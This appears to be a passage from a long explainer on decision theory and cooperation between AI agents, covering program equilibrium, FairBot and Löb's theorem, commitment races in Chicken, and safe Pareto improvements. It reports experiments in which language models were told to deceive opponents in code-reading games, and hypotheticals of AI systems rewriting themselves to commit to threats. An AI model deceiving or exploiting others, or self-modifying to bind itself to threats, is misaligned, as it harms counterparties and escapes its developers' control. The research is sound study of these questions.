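MacDermott and colleagues add that even an agent who understood the supposition would have no way to find out what depends on her procedure. A CDT agent could in principle learn the effects of her acts by running an experiment in which she randomly assigns acts to similar agents in the same situation and records the results. Nobody has described a comparable experiment for changing the output of an algorithm everywhere at once.

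MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a policy-based version of evidential decision theory is probably good enough. The agent treats her policy as evidence about copies and predictors, so she cooperates with her twin and takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem. She would also refuse to pay in Evidential Blackmail, because a policy of refusing costs far less. She can learn all she needs by observing how similar agents have fared. But an agent who is certain of her own policy gives every other policy a probability of zero, and ordinary probability theory doesn't define what she should expect under any of them.

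### How similar do two procedures have to be?

Even an exact copy can be hard to recognise if somebody has disguised it or written it in a different programming language, and partial copies are harder still. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* can draw a diagram for an opponent who matches the agent 80% of the time, because the example states how that opponent works. It offers no general method for an opponent who reasons from a rough model of the agent. Arbital acknowledges that the existing diagrams may not cover anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places.

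How similar two agents must be for cooperation to be the better choice depends on the payoffs. Suppose an agent's opponent is a copy of her with probability λ, and otherwise his move is independent of hers. With the payoffs used here, cooperating gains her 1 if he is a copy and loses her 1 if he isn't, so she should cooperate if λ is above 50%. In one of Arbital's examples, mutual cooperation is worth 100 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 101 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating then gains her 99 against a copy and loses her 1 otherwise, so the threshold is 1%.

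The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried a version of this game on 20 friends. Each cooperator would get $3 from every other cooperator, while each defector would get $5 from every cooperator and $1 from every other defector. Each friend would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter hinted heavily that they were all about equally clever. Five of the first seven to reply defected, as did 14 of the 20 overall.

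Suppose a player believes that k of the other 19 will decide as she does, and that c of the rest will cooperate whatever she does. Cooperating earns her 3(k + c) dollars and defecting earns her 19 + 4c. Even if c is zero, cooperating earns more only if k is at least seven. Arbital estimates from the replies that a typical player's decision was linked to those of about two others. On that estimate, even a player who took these links fully into account should have defected.

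*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure partial similarity. Two agents are similar to the extent that a description of both together is shorter than separate descriptions of each. The paper's idealised learning agents predict their own actions along with everything else they will observe, so what an agent learns about itself can change what it expects of others. The agents initially consider simpler worlds more likely, and worlds that contain similar agents are simpler to describe, so they expect some similarity without reading anyone's code.

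Such an agent cooperates with its twin because it takes its own cooperation as evidence that the twin will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents' hypotheses include the true one, their play approaches a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including those about how its choices are linked to the choices of others. This approach avoids contradictory suppositions, but the agent reasons as evidential decision theory does, so it pays in Evidential Blackmail if it evaluates acts after reading the letter.

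### Training a model against its copies

A training method can also push an AI system towards CDT, even when its opponents are copies of itself. In the 2026 experiment *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on one-round games against other instances of itself. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1.

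The researchers sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If eight of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator scores about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07. Defectors score higher in any mixed group, so training favours defection, even though copies that always cooperate get 1 and copies that always defect get 0. Scoring an answer this way holds the other 15 fixed, much as a CDT agent holds her twin's move fixed.

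After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On a set of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 of its answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. In 20 attempts before training, it never answered that cooperating with a twin was irrational, but it did so 18 times afterwards. The researchers chose a simple set-up so that detecting the effect would take few resources. They think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models directly on such games, and they have no good estimate of how strong the effect would be in more realistic training with several agents.

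## Can programs that read each other's code cooperate without being exploited?

A decision theory for choosing policies helps only if the other player's behaviour depends on the agent's policy, and how much it depends is often unclear. The dependence is exact when both players are programs that can read each other's code. Such programs can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma without letting a defector gain anything, but reading code does much less to resolve Chicken.

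### Submitting a program instead of a move

Suppose Alice and Bob play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma by each submitting a program that reads the other program's source code and then cooperates or defects. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

Tennenholtz's example is a program that compares the two programs' source code, cooperates if they are identical and defects if they aren't. If Alice and Bob both submit it, they get 2 each. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 1. "Always defect" is therefore not the dominant program, even though defecting is still the dominant move. A CDT player can submit the copy-recognising program because her choice of program causally affects what the other player's program does.

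Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds run by AI systems with public code. Each has $10,000 left to spend. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar, but each values cleaning up its own town at 3. If neither cares about the other's town, each gets 40,000 units when both spend on global warming and 30,000 when both spend locally. If only one spends locally, it gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the funds could cooperate by each submitting a program that spends on global warming if the other's program is a copy of it and spends locally otherwise.

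But the two funds would probably have different code, since they support different causes. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding even a comment to one of the programs makes it defect against the original. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

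A program equilibrium can also be very uneven. Tennenholtz proved that the players can reach any pair of average payoffs that their moves can produce, as long as each gets at least the minimum the other could hold them to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1. Alice and Bob could therefore submit identical programs that defect against any other code but, against each other, have Alice always cooperate and Bob cooperate 60% of the time. Alice would average 1.2 and Bob 2.4, and neither could gain by switching programs. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

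### Running the other program

A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. It could run the opponent's program and copy the result. But if both programs do this, each run starts another, and neither program ever finishes.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with randomness. With a small probability, say 1%, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs its opponent and copies the resulting move. When two copies play each other, each starts a chain of nested runs that ends when one run cooperates immediately and all the others copy it. With a probability of 1%, the chain lasts 100 runs on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with nested runs in place of rounds.

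A program that always defects can exploit this one slightly, because this one cooperates with it 1% of the time. The defecting program averages 1.02, but it would have got 2 by cooperating, so its designer has no reason to prefer defection.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues describe *FairBot*, a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, instead of simulating the opponent. If it finds a proof, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The proof must be in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express statements about programs by representing the programs as numbers. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

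Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but this is harder to see. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none gave a correct argument at first.

The explanation is *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove that if a statement S has a proof, then S is true. The theorem implies that the system can also prove S.

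Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S had a proof, each FairBot could find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and S would be true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove S, and both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, outline why the theorem holds in this case. The proof uses a sentence, L, that refers to itself: "If L has a proof, then both FairBots cooperate." Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Combining this with L gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate, and such a proof makes them cooperate. So if L has a proof, both FairBots cooperate. This is what L states, so the reasoning is a proof of L. L therefore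 has a proof, and both FairBots cooperate.

A similar argument can lead to mutual defection. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other because a proof of mutual defection would make both of them defect. FairBot seems less generous but does better, because it requires a proof before cooperating rather than before defecting.

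Critch and colleagues left open what happens when FairBot meets the generous program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that FairBot defects and the generous program cooperates if both search proofs up to the same length. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, and the generous program gets 0.

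Unlike copy-recognising programs, two FairBots can cooperate even if their designers used different programming languages or somewhat different axioms. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld considers which cooperative programs cooperate with one another. FairBot and the program that simulates its opponent do, for example. If there were a proof that the simulating program was certain to cooperate, FairBot would cooperate. The simulating program would then cooperate too, since it either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot. Because this implication is itself provable, Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

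### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake. They imagine someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, whatever she does. One could describe this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody thinks she should therefore cooperate with it by infecting her friends.

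An improved program, *PrudentBot*, cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The second condition makes PrudentBot defect against programs that cooperate with everyone.

To check the extra condition, PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system than FairBot. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because it finds no proof that the program will cooperate. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself. PrudentBot therefore adds this assumption as an axiom when it checks how its opponent treats defectors.

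The table shows each program's score. A score of 2 means both programs cooperate, and a score of 1 means both defect.

| Opponent | Copy-recogniser gets | FairBot gets | PrudentBot gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy-recogniser | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 2 | 2 |

FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate only after proving that their opponent will, so neither can get 0. For the same reason, no opponent can get more than 2 from either of them. Any pairing of the two is therefore a program equilibrium. PrudentBot does, however, exploit programs that always cooperate.

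No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, somebody could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues also describe *TrollBot*, which cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program would cooperate with a constant defector. FairBot and PrudentBot each get 1 against TrollBot.

### Limited computing time and causal decision theory

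The versions of FairBot and PrudentBot that Barasz and colleagues analyse can search through infinitely many proofs, which no real program can do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a fixed number of characters. Two FairBots still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. If the limit is too low, FairBot finds no proof and defects, even against a program that always cooperates.

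Trying every string of characters in alphabetical order would take far too long. Critch and colleagues note that the order doesn't affect the result, so both programs could try the proof of mutual cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second. FairBot would still defect against a cooperative program whose code is too complicated for it to analyse.

PrudentBot is harder to adapt because it has to prove that other programs' searches fail. Duclaux and colleagues explain that such a proof may be longer than the search limit allows. How much longer is an open problem in logic.

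Critch sees FairBot as a challenge to CDT. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and will print their moves at the same time. One has found its proof and is about to print "cooperate". Nothing in the other room can now change this, so by CDT's reasoning the other FairBot would do better to print "defect" and get 3. Critch replies that no program could get 3 this way, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate.

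A causal decision theorist can avoid this problem when she chooses which program to submit. If she expects her opponent to submit FairBot, she can submit FairBot too and get 2. If she submits the formal CDT program, which plays its best response to whatever move it can prove its opponent will make, both programs defect and she gets 1. CDT therefore recommends that she submit a program that doesn't follow CDT, just as it recommends that a program rewrite itself before somebody copies it.

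The disagreement is about what a program should do once it is running. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that program equilibrium avoids this question because it requires only the designers to be rational. Program equilibrium doesn't explain how an agent could work out for itself that it should behave like FairBot.

### What carries over to Chicken

In Chicken, a driver who goes straight can limit the other's payoff to at most −1. Tennenholtz's theorem therefore implies that both drivers swerving is a possible program equilibrium, as is either outcome in which only one swerves.

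Proof search doesn't select one of these. One possible program always goes straight. A *reciprocator* swerves only if it can prove that the other driver will swerve, while a *yielder* goes straight only if it can prove that. The forum post *modal chicken* looks for something similar to the yielder, a program that swerves against itself and swerves against others only if they go straight.

Two reciprocators both swerve, for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate. Two yielders also swerve. If either had a proof that the other would swerve, both would have one and both would go straight, so the proof would be wrong.

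When a reciprocator meets a yielder, the reciprocator goes straight. It would swerve only if it had a proof that the yielder would swerve. But the yielder could then prove that the reciprocator would swerve, and would go straight, so the reciprocator's proof would be wrong. The yielder finds no proof that the reciprocator will swerve, so it swerves. In the table, the first number is the row player's payoff.

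| | Always straight | Reciprocator | Yielder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always straight | −10, −10 | −10, −10 | +1, −1 |
| Reciprocator | −10, −10 | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
| Yielder | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |

Against these three opponents, the reciprocator never does worse than the program that always goes straight, and it doesn't crash into copies of itself. Two reciprocators are in equilibrium, but so are a yielder and a program that always goes straight. In the second case, the player who submits the yielder gets −1, just as a CDT driver does against a committed opponent. A reciprocator and a program that always goes straight crash into each other.

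The players therefore still have to settle who gives way, but they now do so by choosing programs. Barasz and colleagues list this as an open problem. In games with several reasonable outcomes, programs like theirs leave the players with a coordination or bargaining problem and no guidance on how to solve it.

Other games may have no equilibrium among proof-based programs. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two moves match and the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that this game has no such equilibrium, even if the players choose their programs at random.

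### When the code is only partly visible

FairBot relies on each program being able to read all of the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues define a game of *partial transparency*, in which a program receives only a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. The belief depends on the program actually submitted, but several programs may produce the same belief.

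If a program's belief always identifies its opponent exactly, the game is the ordinary program game. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, choosing a program amounts to choosing a move. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on whether a player can change her program's move without changing what her opponent's program believes. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can always do this, they can reach only the equilibria of the original game, at least when they don't choose their programs at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could replace a cooperative program with a defector that looks the same to her opponent, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome. Testing a program has the same weakness if its designer can make it behave differently outside the tests.

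The paper adapts FairBot by adding a *caution level*. The new program adds up the probabilities of all the possible opponents that it can prove would cooperate with it if they could identify it with certainty, and it cooperates if the total reaches its caution level. For example, a program with a caution level of 80% cooperates if it assigns an 85% probability to a cooperative opponent and 15% to one that always defects. It gets 0 if the opponent turns out to be the defector. FairBot therefore loses its guarantee against exploitation when transparency is only partial.

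Duclaux and colleagues then calculated the equilibria for eight programs, with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. They measured transparency by how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the belief removes. In one version, the belief depends on how similarly the programs behave, and in the other, it depends on how similar their code is.

| Caution level | Type of belief | Transparency needed for full cooperation |
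|---|---|---|
| 50% | Similar code | 7% |
| 50% | Similar behaviour | 14% |
| 80% | Similar behaviour | 48% |
| 100% | Either | 100% |

At an 80% caution level with beliefs about behaviour, every equilibrium at 47% transparency is mutual defection, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appears at 48%. In simulations where successful programs became more common, every population reached full cooperation at or above the threshold, and none did below it.

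The sharp thresholds depend on the outcomes the researchers assumed for a few match-ups that involve the open problem about proof lengths. When they assumed the other outcomes, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. Using a different set of programs could also move the thresholds. The theorem about undetectable changes doesn't depend on the assumed outcomes or the set of programs.

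### Language models as programmers

A language model can write a player's program, so the player doesn't need to be a logician. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether models could understand other programs' strategies. They showed each model the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most accurate, at 87.6%. Its accuracy was still 84.2% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name. Newer models are much better at programming than these 2025 models.

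The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code and played a ten-round game. The models then saw each other's code and the results and wrote new programs, repeating this for ten versions in all. The researchers told some models only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

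In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models settled on simple variants of tit for tat. The deceptive models took some advantage of the honest ones, but they didn't do much better than their opponents overall. In simulations where the more successful types of model spread, an all-honest population and an all-deceptive population were both stable.

The results were different in the *Coin Game*, where the models told only to maximise their payoff took over the simulated population. In this game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point by taking a coin of her own colour and loses 2 if her opponent takes one.

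The experiment offers little evidence that models will invent something like FairBot. Their programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first version and much less afterwards. The models mostly adapted by writing a new program after seeing the old ones, and the programs responded to earlier moves. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation over ten rounds by responding to earlier moves, but a single round has none, so a program has to rely on its opponent's code.

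## What happens when both sides choose policies?

A driver whose policy is to go straight whatever happens beats a CDT driver who sees or predicts that she will go straight. But if she meets another driver with the same policy, they crash and both get −10. How well the policy does therefore depends on how many other drivers have adopted it.

Suppose drivers in a large population meet at random, and some have visibly committed to going straight. The others swerve when they meet a committed driver, and also when they meet each other. If x is the share of committed drivers, a committed driver averages

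(1 − x) × 1 + x × (−10) = 1 − 11x

If a share x of drivers commit, an uncommitted driver loses 1 against each committed driver and gets 0 against everyone else, so she averages −x. Committing gives a higher average only while x is below 10%.

| Share of drivers committed | Committed driver averages | Uncommitted driver averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.89 | −0.01 |
| 5% | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| 10% | −0.10 | −0.10 |
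| 20% | −1.20 | −0.20 |

If drivers switch to whichever policy is doing better, the share of committed drivers settles at 10%. At that share, 1% of meetings end in a crash, and committed drivers and the rest both average −0.1. Everyone would have averaged 0 if nobody had been able to commit.

A population can settle at 10% because drivers see how others have done and adjust, but two agents who meet only once, with a lot at stake, have no earlier crashes to learn from.

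### The race to commit

A *commitment race* happens when each side gains by committing before it learns of the other's commitment. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who care only about the expected consequences of their acts are prone to such races. These agents ignore how their options came about, including whether somebody created those options to exploit them. They threaten others who seem likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless doing so would hurt their reputation too much. A CDT agent with purely selfish goals behaves this way, so when two of them meet, each wants to be the one who makes the threat.

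The two sides may also commit to incompatible demands even if neither intends to be aggressive. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think about game theory for a while, then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the *Nash bargaining solution* gives, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* as its standard, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When the two systems meet years later, they end up at war.

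These rules can differ. Suppose two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree, and the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about $67 and the second about $33, so that each gets two thirds of the most they could hope for. If the first has committed to refuse anything less than $67 and the second to refuse anything less than $50, they can't reach a deal.

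Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might fail to see this danger and make better commitments, because the incentive to commit early pushes them to do so before they have thought enough. Both would benefit from learning more first, but each gains by committing sooner, much as each player in the centipede game gains by stopping before the other does.

Kokotajlo also expects AI systems to bind themselves more easily than people can, because they can alter their own code. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat would have been much more dangerous if she could have committed to it. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing them.

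In a commitment race, moving "first" means committing before learning about the other side, rather than committing earlier in time. Suppose one driver tears off his steering wheel at noon and the other tears off hers at one o'clock. If she hasn't heard about his, it doesn't deter her, and they crash. But if he tore his off only because he had predicted that she would give way, he was responding to her policy. She could have stopped him by having a different policy, even though she acts an hour later.

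An agent can also learn about an opponent just by thinking. A driver who works out what her opponent will do may conclude that he will go straight, and then her best response is to swerve. If he can foresee this, he has a motive to go straight. She may therefore want to commit before she thinks about him at all, even though that is when she is most likely to be wrong about him.

### Does updatelessness remove the race?

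An updateless agent can follow a policy as though she had committed to it in advance, so she seems to have no need to rush to commit. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that this only moves the problem elsewhere. The agent's policy depends on her *prior*, the probabilities she starts with, and on which later discoveries she lets affect her actions.

Suppose an updateless driver starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that her opponent will go straight regardless, and a 90% chance that he will predict her policy and best-respond to it. Never giving way is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1. Giving way is worth −1, because both kinds of opponent then go straight. She therefore never gives way, and would do the same for any initial chance below 2/11, or about 18%, that her opponent will go straight regardless.

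If her opponent has the same beliefs about her as she has about him, he adopts the same policy and they crash. Both calculated correctly, and both knew a crash was possible. They would have swerved if they had known they were running the same procedure, but two drivers can share these beliefs without being copies.

Yudkowsky objected in a comment on Soto's post that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because whatever she learns, she can respond in the way her earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees that she can learn anything, but replies that she still has to decide in advance which facts may change what she does. If she lets her move depend on her opponent's commitment, he can exploit her by committing not to swerve, but if she doesn't, she crashes into opponents who really won't swerve.

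She can't avoid this choice by gathering all the information first and then deciding what to use. An opponent can still exploit that decision if it depends on what she has found out, and if it doesn't, she has in effect settled her policy in advance. Soto concludes that no rule for making the choice is right for every prior.

Defenders of updatelessness answer that a sensible agent need not yield just because she learns of a commitment. One of Soto's readers suggests that she should go straight often enough that her opponent would have done better by cooperating. Suppose he could have averaged 0 by agreeing to toss a coin for who swerves. If she swerves with probability s when she learns that he has committed to going straight, he averages 11s − 10, which is below 0 if s is less than 10/11. If she swerves 90% of the time, he averages −0.1 and has no reason to commit.

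If this deterrent fails and the other driver commits anyway, she averages −1.9, whereas always swerving would have got her −1. A comment on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* suggests that a sensible agent might swerve for a natural boulder, but not for an agent who became like a boulder because he expected others to swerve. To apply this rule, she has to know why he committed.

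The deterrent also works only if her opponent takes it into account before he commits. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, asks why she should expect him to. She refuses to let her policy depend on his because she doesn't want him to exploit her, and he may refuse to let his depend on hers for the same reason. Two updateless agents who ignore each other's demands are again playing a simultaneous game of Chicken.

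### Why rational agents may still fail to coordinate

DiGiovanni argues more broadly that a conflict can leave both sides worse off even if each was right to risk it, given its beliefs. An agent may think the likely gain from a high demand outweighs a small chance of a fight. If both think so, both make high demands and they fight, although afterwards they can both name a deal they would have preferred.

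The successes of programs like FairBot don't settle this, because players in the Prisoner's Dilemma agree that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, while drivers in Chicken disagree about who should swerve. More intelligence may not help, because the opponent may become more intelligent too. Soto compares this to Go, where a stronger player finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself.

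A common proposal is to make a fair demand and to reject the other side's demands more often the more unfair they are. DiGiovanni thinks this prevents conflict only if nearly everyone does it, or if the other side responds to it. Even agents who accept the same decision theory may make different demands, because they model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence.

Yudkowsky has proposed a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to compromise. Each starts from the outcome it considers fair and then offers a series of alternatives that are worse for both, and especially for itself. If an agent thinks 100 points each is fair, it might next offer to take 98 and give the other agent 99, then 96 and 98. They eventually agree on an outcome that wastes something but is better than fighting, and neither can gain by exaggerating its idea of fairness.

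DiGiovanni points out that one side may refuse to take part in the procedure. It may be confident that the other side will back down anyway, and fear that the other side would demand more if the procedure protected that side from the worst outcome. The other side could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded in a situation that never arose. DiGiovanni still expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more opponents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one.

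### Agreeing on who gives way

In Chicken, the drivers can use a *shared random device*, such as a coin that both can see, to choose who swerves. With a fair coin, each averages 0, which is better than the −0.1 they get when they randomise separately. They don't need to commit to following the result, since a driver who loses the toss and expects the other to go straight does better by swerving.

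The device helps only if both drivers accept it before either commits. They also have to agree on the odds. If one driver wins 60% of the time, she averages +0.2 and the other averages −0.2, so each has a motive to commit early to favorable odds.

The drivers can also make their commitments depend on each other's policies, as the reciprocator programs do, but this doesn't prevent a crash with an opponent who always goes straight.

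A more cautious commitment would include a promise to back down if the other side has made an incompatible commitment. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains why agents may not want to make such a promise. Suppose two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource, and neither can immediately check what the other has done. Both may end up demanding 60%. Each could have promised to withdraw its demand in that case, but an opponent who knew about the promise could demand more and wait for the withdrawal. Each may therefore prefer an unconditional demand.

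### Changing one's mind about a commitment

An agent may also discover that she committed without thinking of an important possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin describe a driver, Alice, who adopts a policy of never swerving because she assumes that her opponent will foresee this and swerve. When she sees him go straight, it occurs to her for the first time that some opponents might do so whatever they predict.

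If Alice is *closed-minded*, she ignores this thought and keeps to her policy. If she is *open-minded*, she asks what probability she should have given to reckless opponents at the start, and switches to the policy that would have looked best given that probability. With the payoffs used here, she swerves if the probability is above 2/11.

| Alice's opponent | Closed-minded Alice gets | Open-minded Alice gets |
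|---|---|---|
| Predicts her and best-responds | +1 | −1 |
| Goes straight regardless | −10 | −1 |

The open-minded figures depend on her swerving once she has thought of reckless opponents. An ordinary opponent who can predict this goes straight so that she thinks of them and swerves.

Macé and colleagues show that in some problems no policy is both best by the agent's revised beliefs and able to protect her from this kind of manipulation. They prefer open-mindedness, even though others can sometimes exploit it. For instance, if Alice thinks half of all opponents are reckless, a closed-minded policy averages −4.5 and an open-minded one averages −1.

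### Making conflict less costly

All these remedies require at least one side to change what it demands or when it gives way. A *safe Pareto improvement* instead changes how the agents bargain so that everyone is at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. One way is to reduce the damage from a failed negotiation while both sides go on bargaining as if the damage were unchanged.

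The second half of that condition is essential. Suppose the drivers pad their cars, so that a crash gives each of them a payoff of −2 instead of −10. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each goes straight half the time instead of a tenth of the time, and both do worse than before. They do better than before only if they keep driving as if the payoff from a crash were still −10.

| | Chance that each goes straight | Average payoff |
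|---|---|---|
| Crash costs 10 | 10% | −0.10 |
| Crash costs 2 and the drivers adjust | 50% | −0.50 |
| Crash costs 2 and the drivers act as if it cost 10 | 10% | −0.02 |

In the last case, it doesn't matter how the drivers would have played the original game. If they would have crashed, they now get −2 instead of −10, and otherwise nothing changes. They don't need to agree on who should swerve or on what is fair.

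A *surrogate goal* is a new goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed an early form of the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Suppose the trading program in Counterfactual Blackmail came to care about a worthless file. It would give in to a threat against the file as often as to a threat against its fortune that would be slightly worse for the blackmailer to carry out. He would then slightly prefer to threaten the file, and would have no reason to demand more than before. If he carried out the threat, the program would lose only the file.

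Another method is *renegotiation*. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents negotiate over which values to give a powerful successor. One demands a 50% share for its values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but agree that if the demands clash, each will try to take control without using the device. They could also simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting.

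DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define the idea for players who submit programs. Let p be the programs they would have submitted, f(p) the modified programs, and U the players' payoffs. The change f is a safe Pareto improvement if

U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every p

and at least one player does strictly better for some p.

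*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) uses a different definition, in which the players replace the original game with another. The paper assumes that the players will play the two games in the same way if they have the same structure. Whatever would have happened in the original game, the matching outcome in the new one is then at least as good for everyone.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) have players choose moves in a *token game* and commit to real actions that depend on the result. The players can also destroy value or transfer it to each other or to an outsider, such as an insurer. In the paper's experiments, these methods substantially outperformed earlier ones.

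### When would agents accept the change?

A change that benefits everyone can still tempt each side to cheat. If one driver still goes straight only 10% of the time and the payoff from a crash is now −2, the other averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 by always going straight. Each driver therefore needs assurance that the other won't become more aggressive because crashes are milder.

DiGiovanni's agenda describes two versions of this requirement. Under *participation independence*, an agent demands the same whether or not the other side takes part. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent could meet the first requirement but not the second. For example, it might demand 60% from everyone because it expects most opponents to take part, but it would have demanded only 50% if it had known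 that its opponent wouldn't. Researchers haven't settled whether the second requirement is necessary.

The sides might also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each side prefers to take part and both choose the same improvement. Each then does at least as well as if it had given in completely to the other's demands. In Chicken, two drivers who both insisted on going straight would each get at least −1.

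The proof assumes that the agents commit independently and that each can check exactly how the other's program would have responded to different programs. It also assumes that they don't expect that opponents who refuse to participate will punish those who do. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument may still hold without independent commitments, but says this needs checking.

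Timing may matter too. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before it settles its demands has a reason to keep them moderate, because it will care about any threat that is carried out. If it settles its demands first, it can set them high and let its successor bear the risk. A rule adopted for other reasons could also prevent an agent from adopting a surrogate goal. In DiGiovanni's example, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

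DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement, but that the risk of early mistakes is large enough to be worth working on. The agenda, published in April 2026, includes plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out such improvements. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains how to run these tests. By the time of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), its researchers had reported their first tests and were building a benchmark of how well models reason about the subject. They said a shortage of people was limiting their progress, and were running a four-week course in August to train more.

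## Does losing these games show that causal decision theory is irrational?

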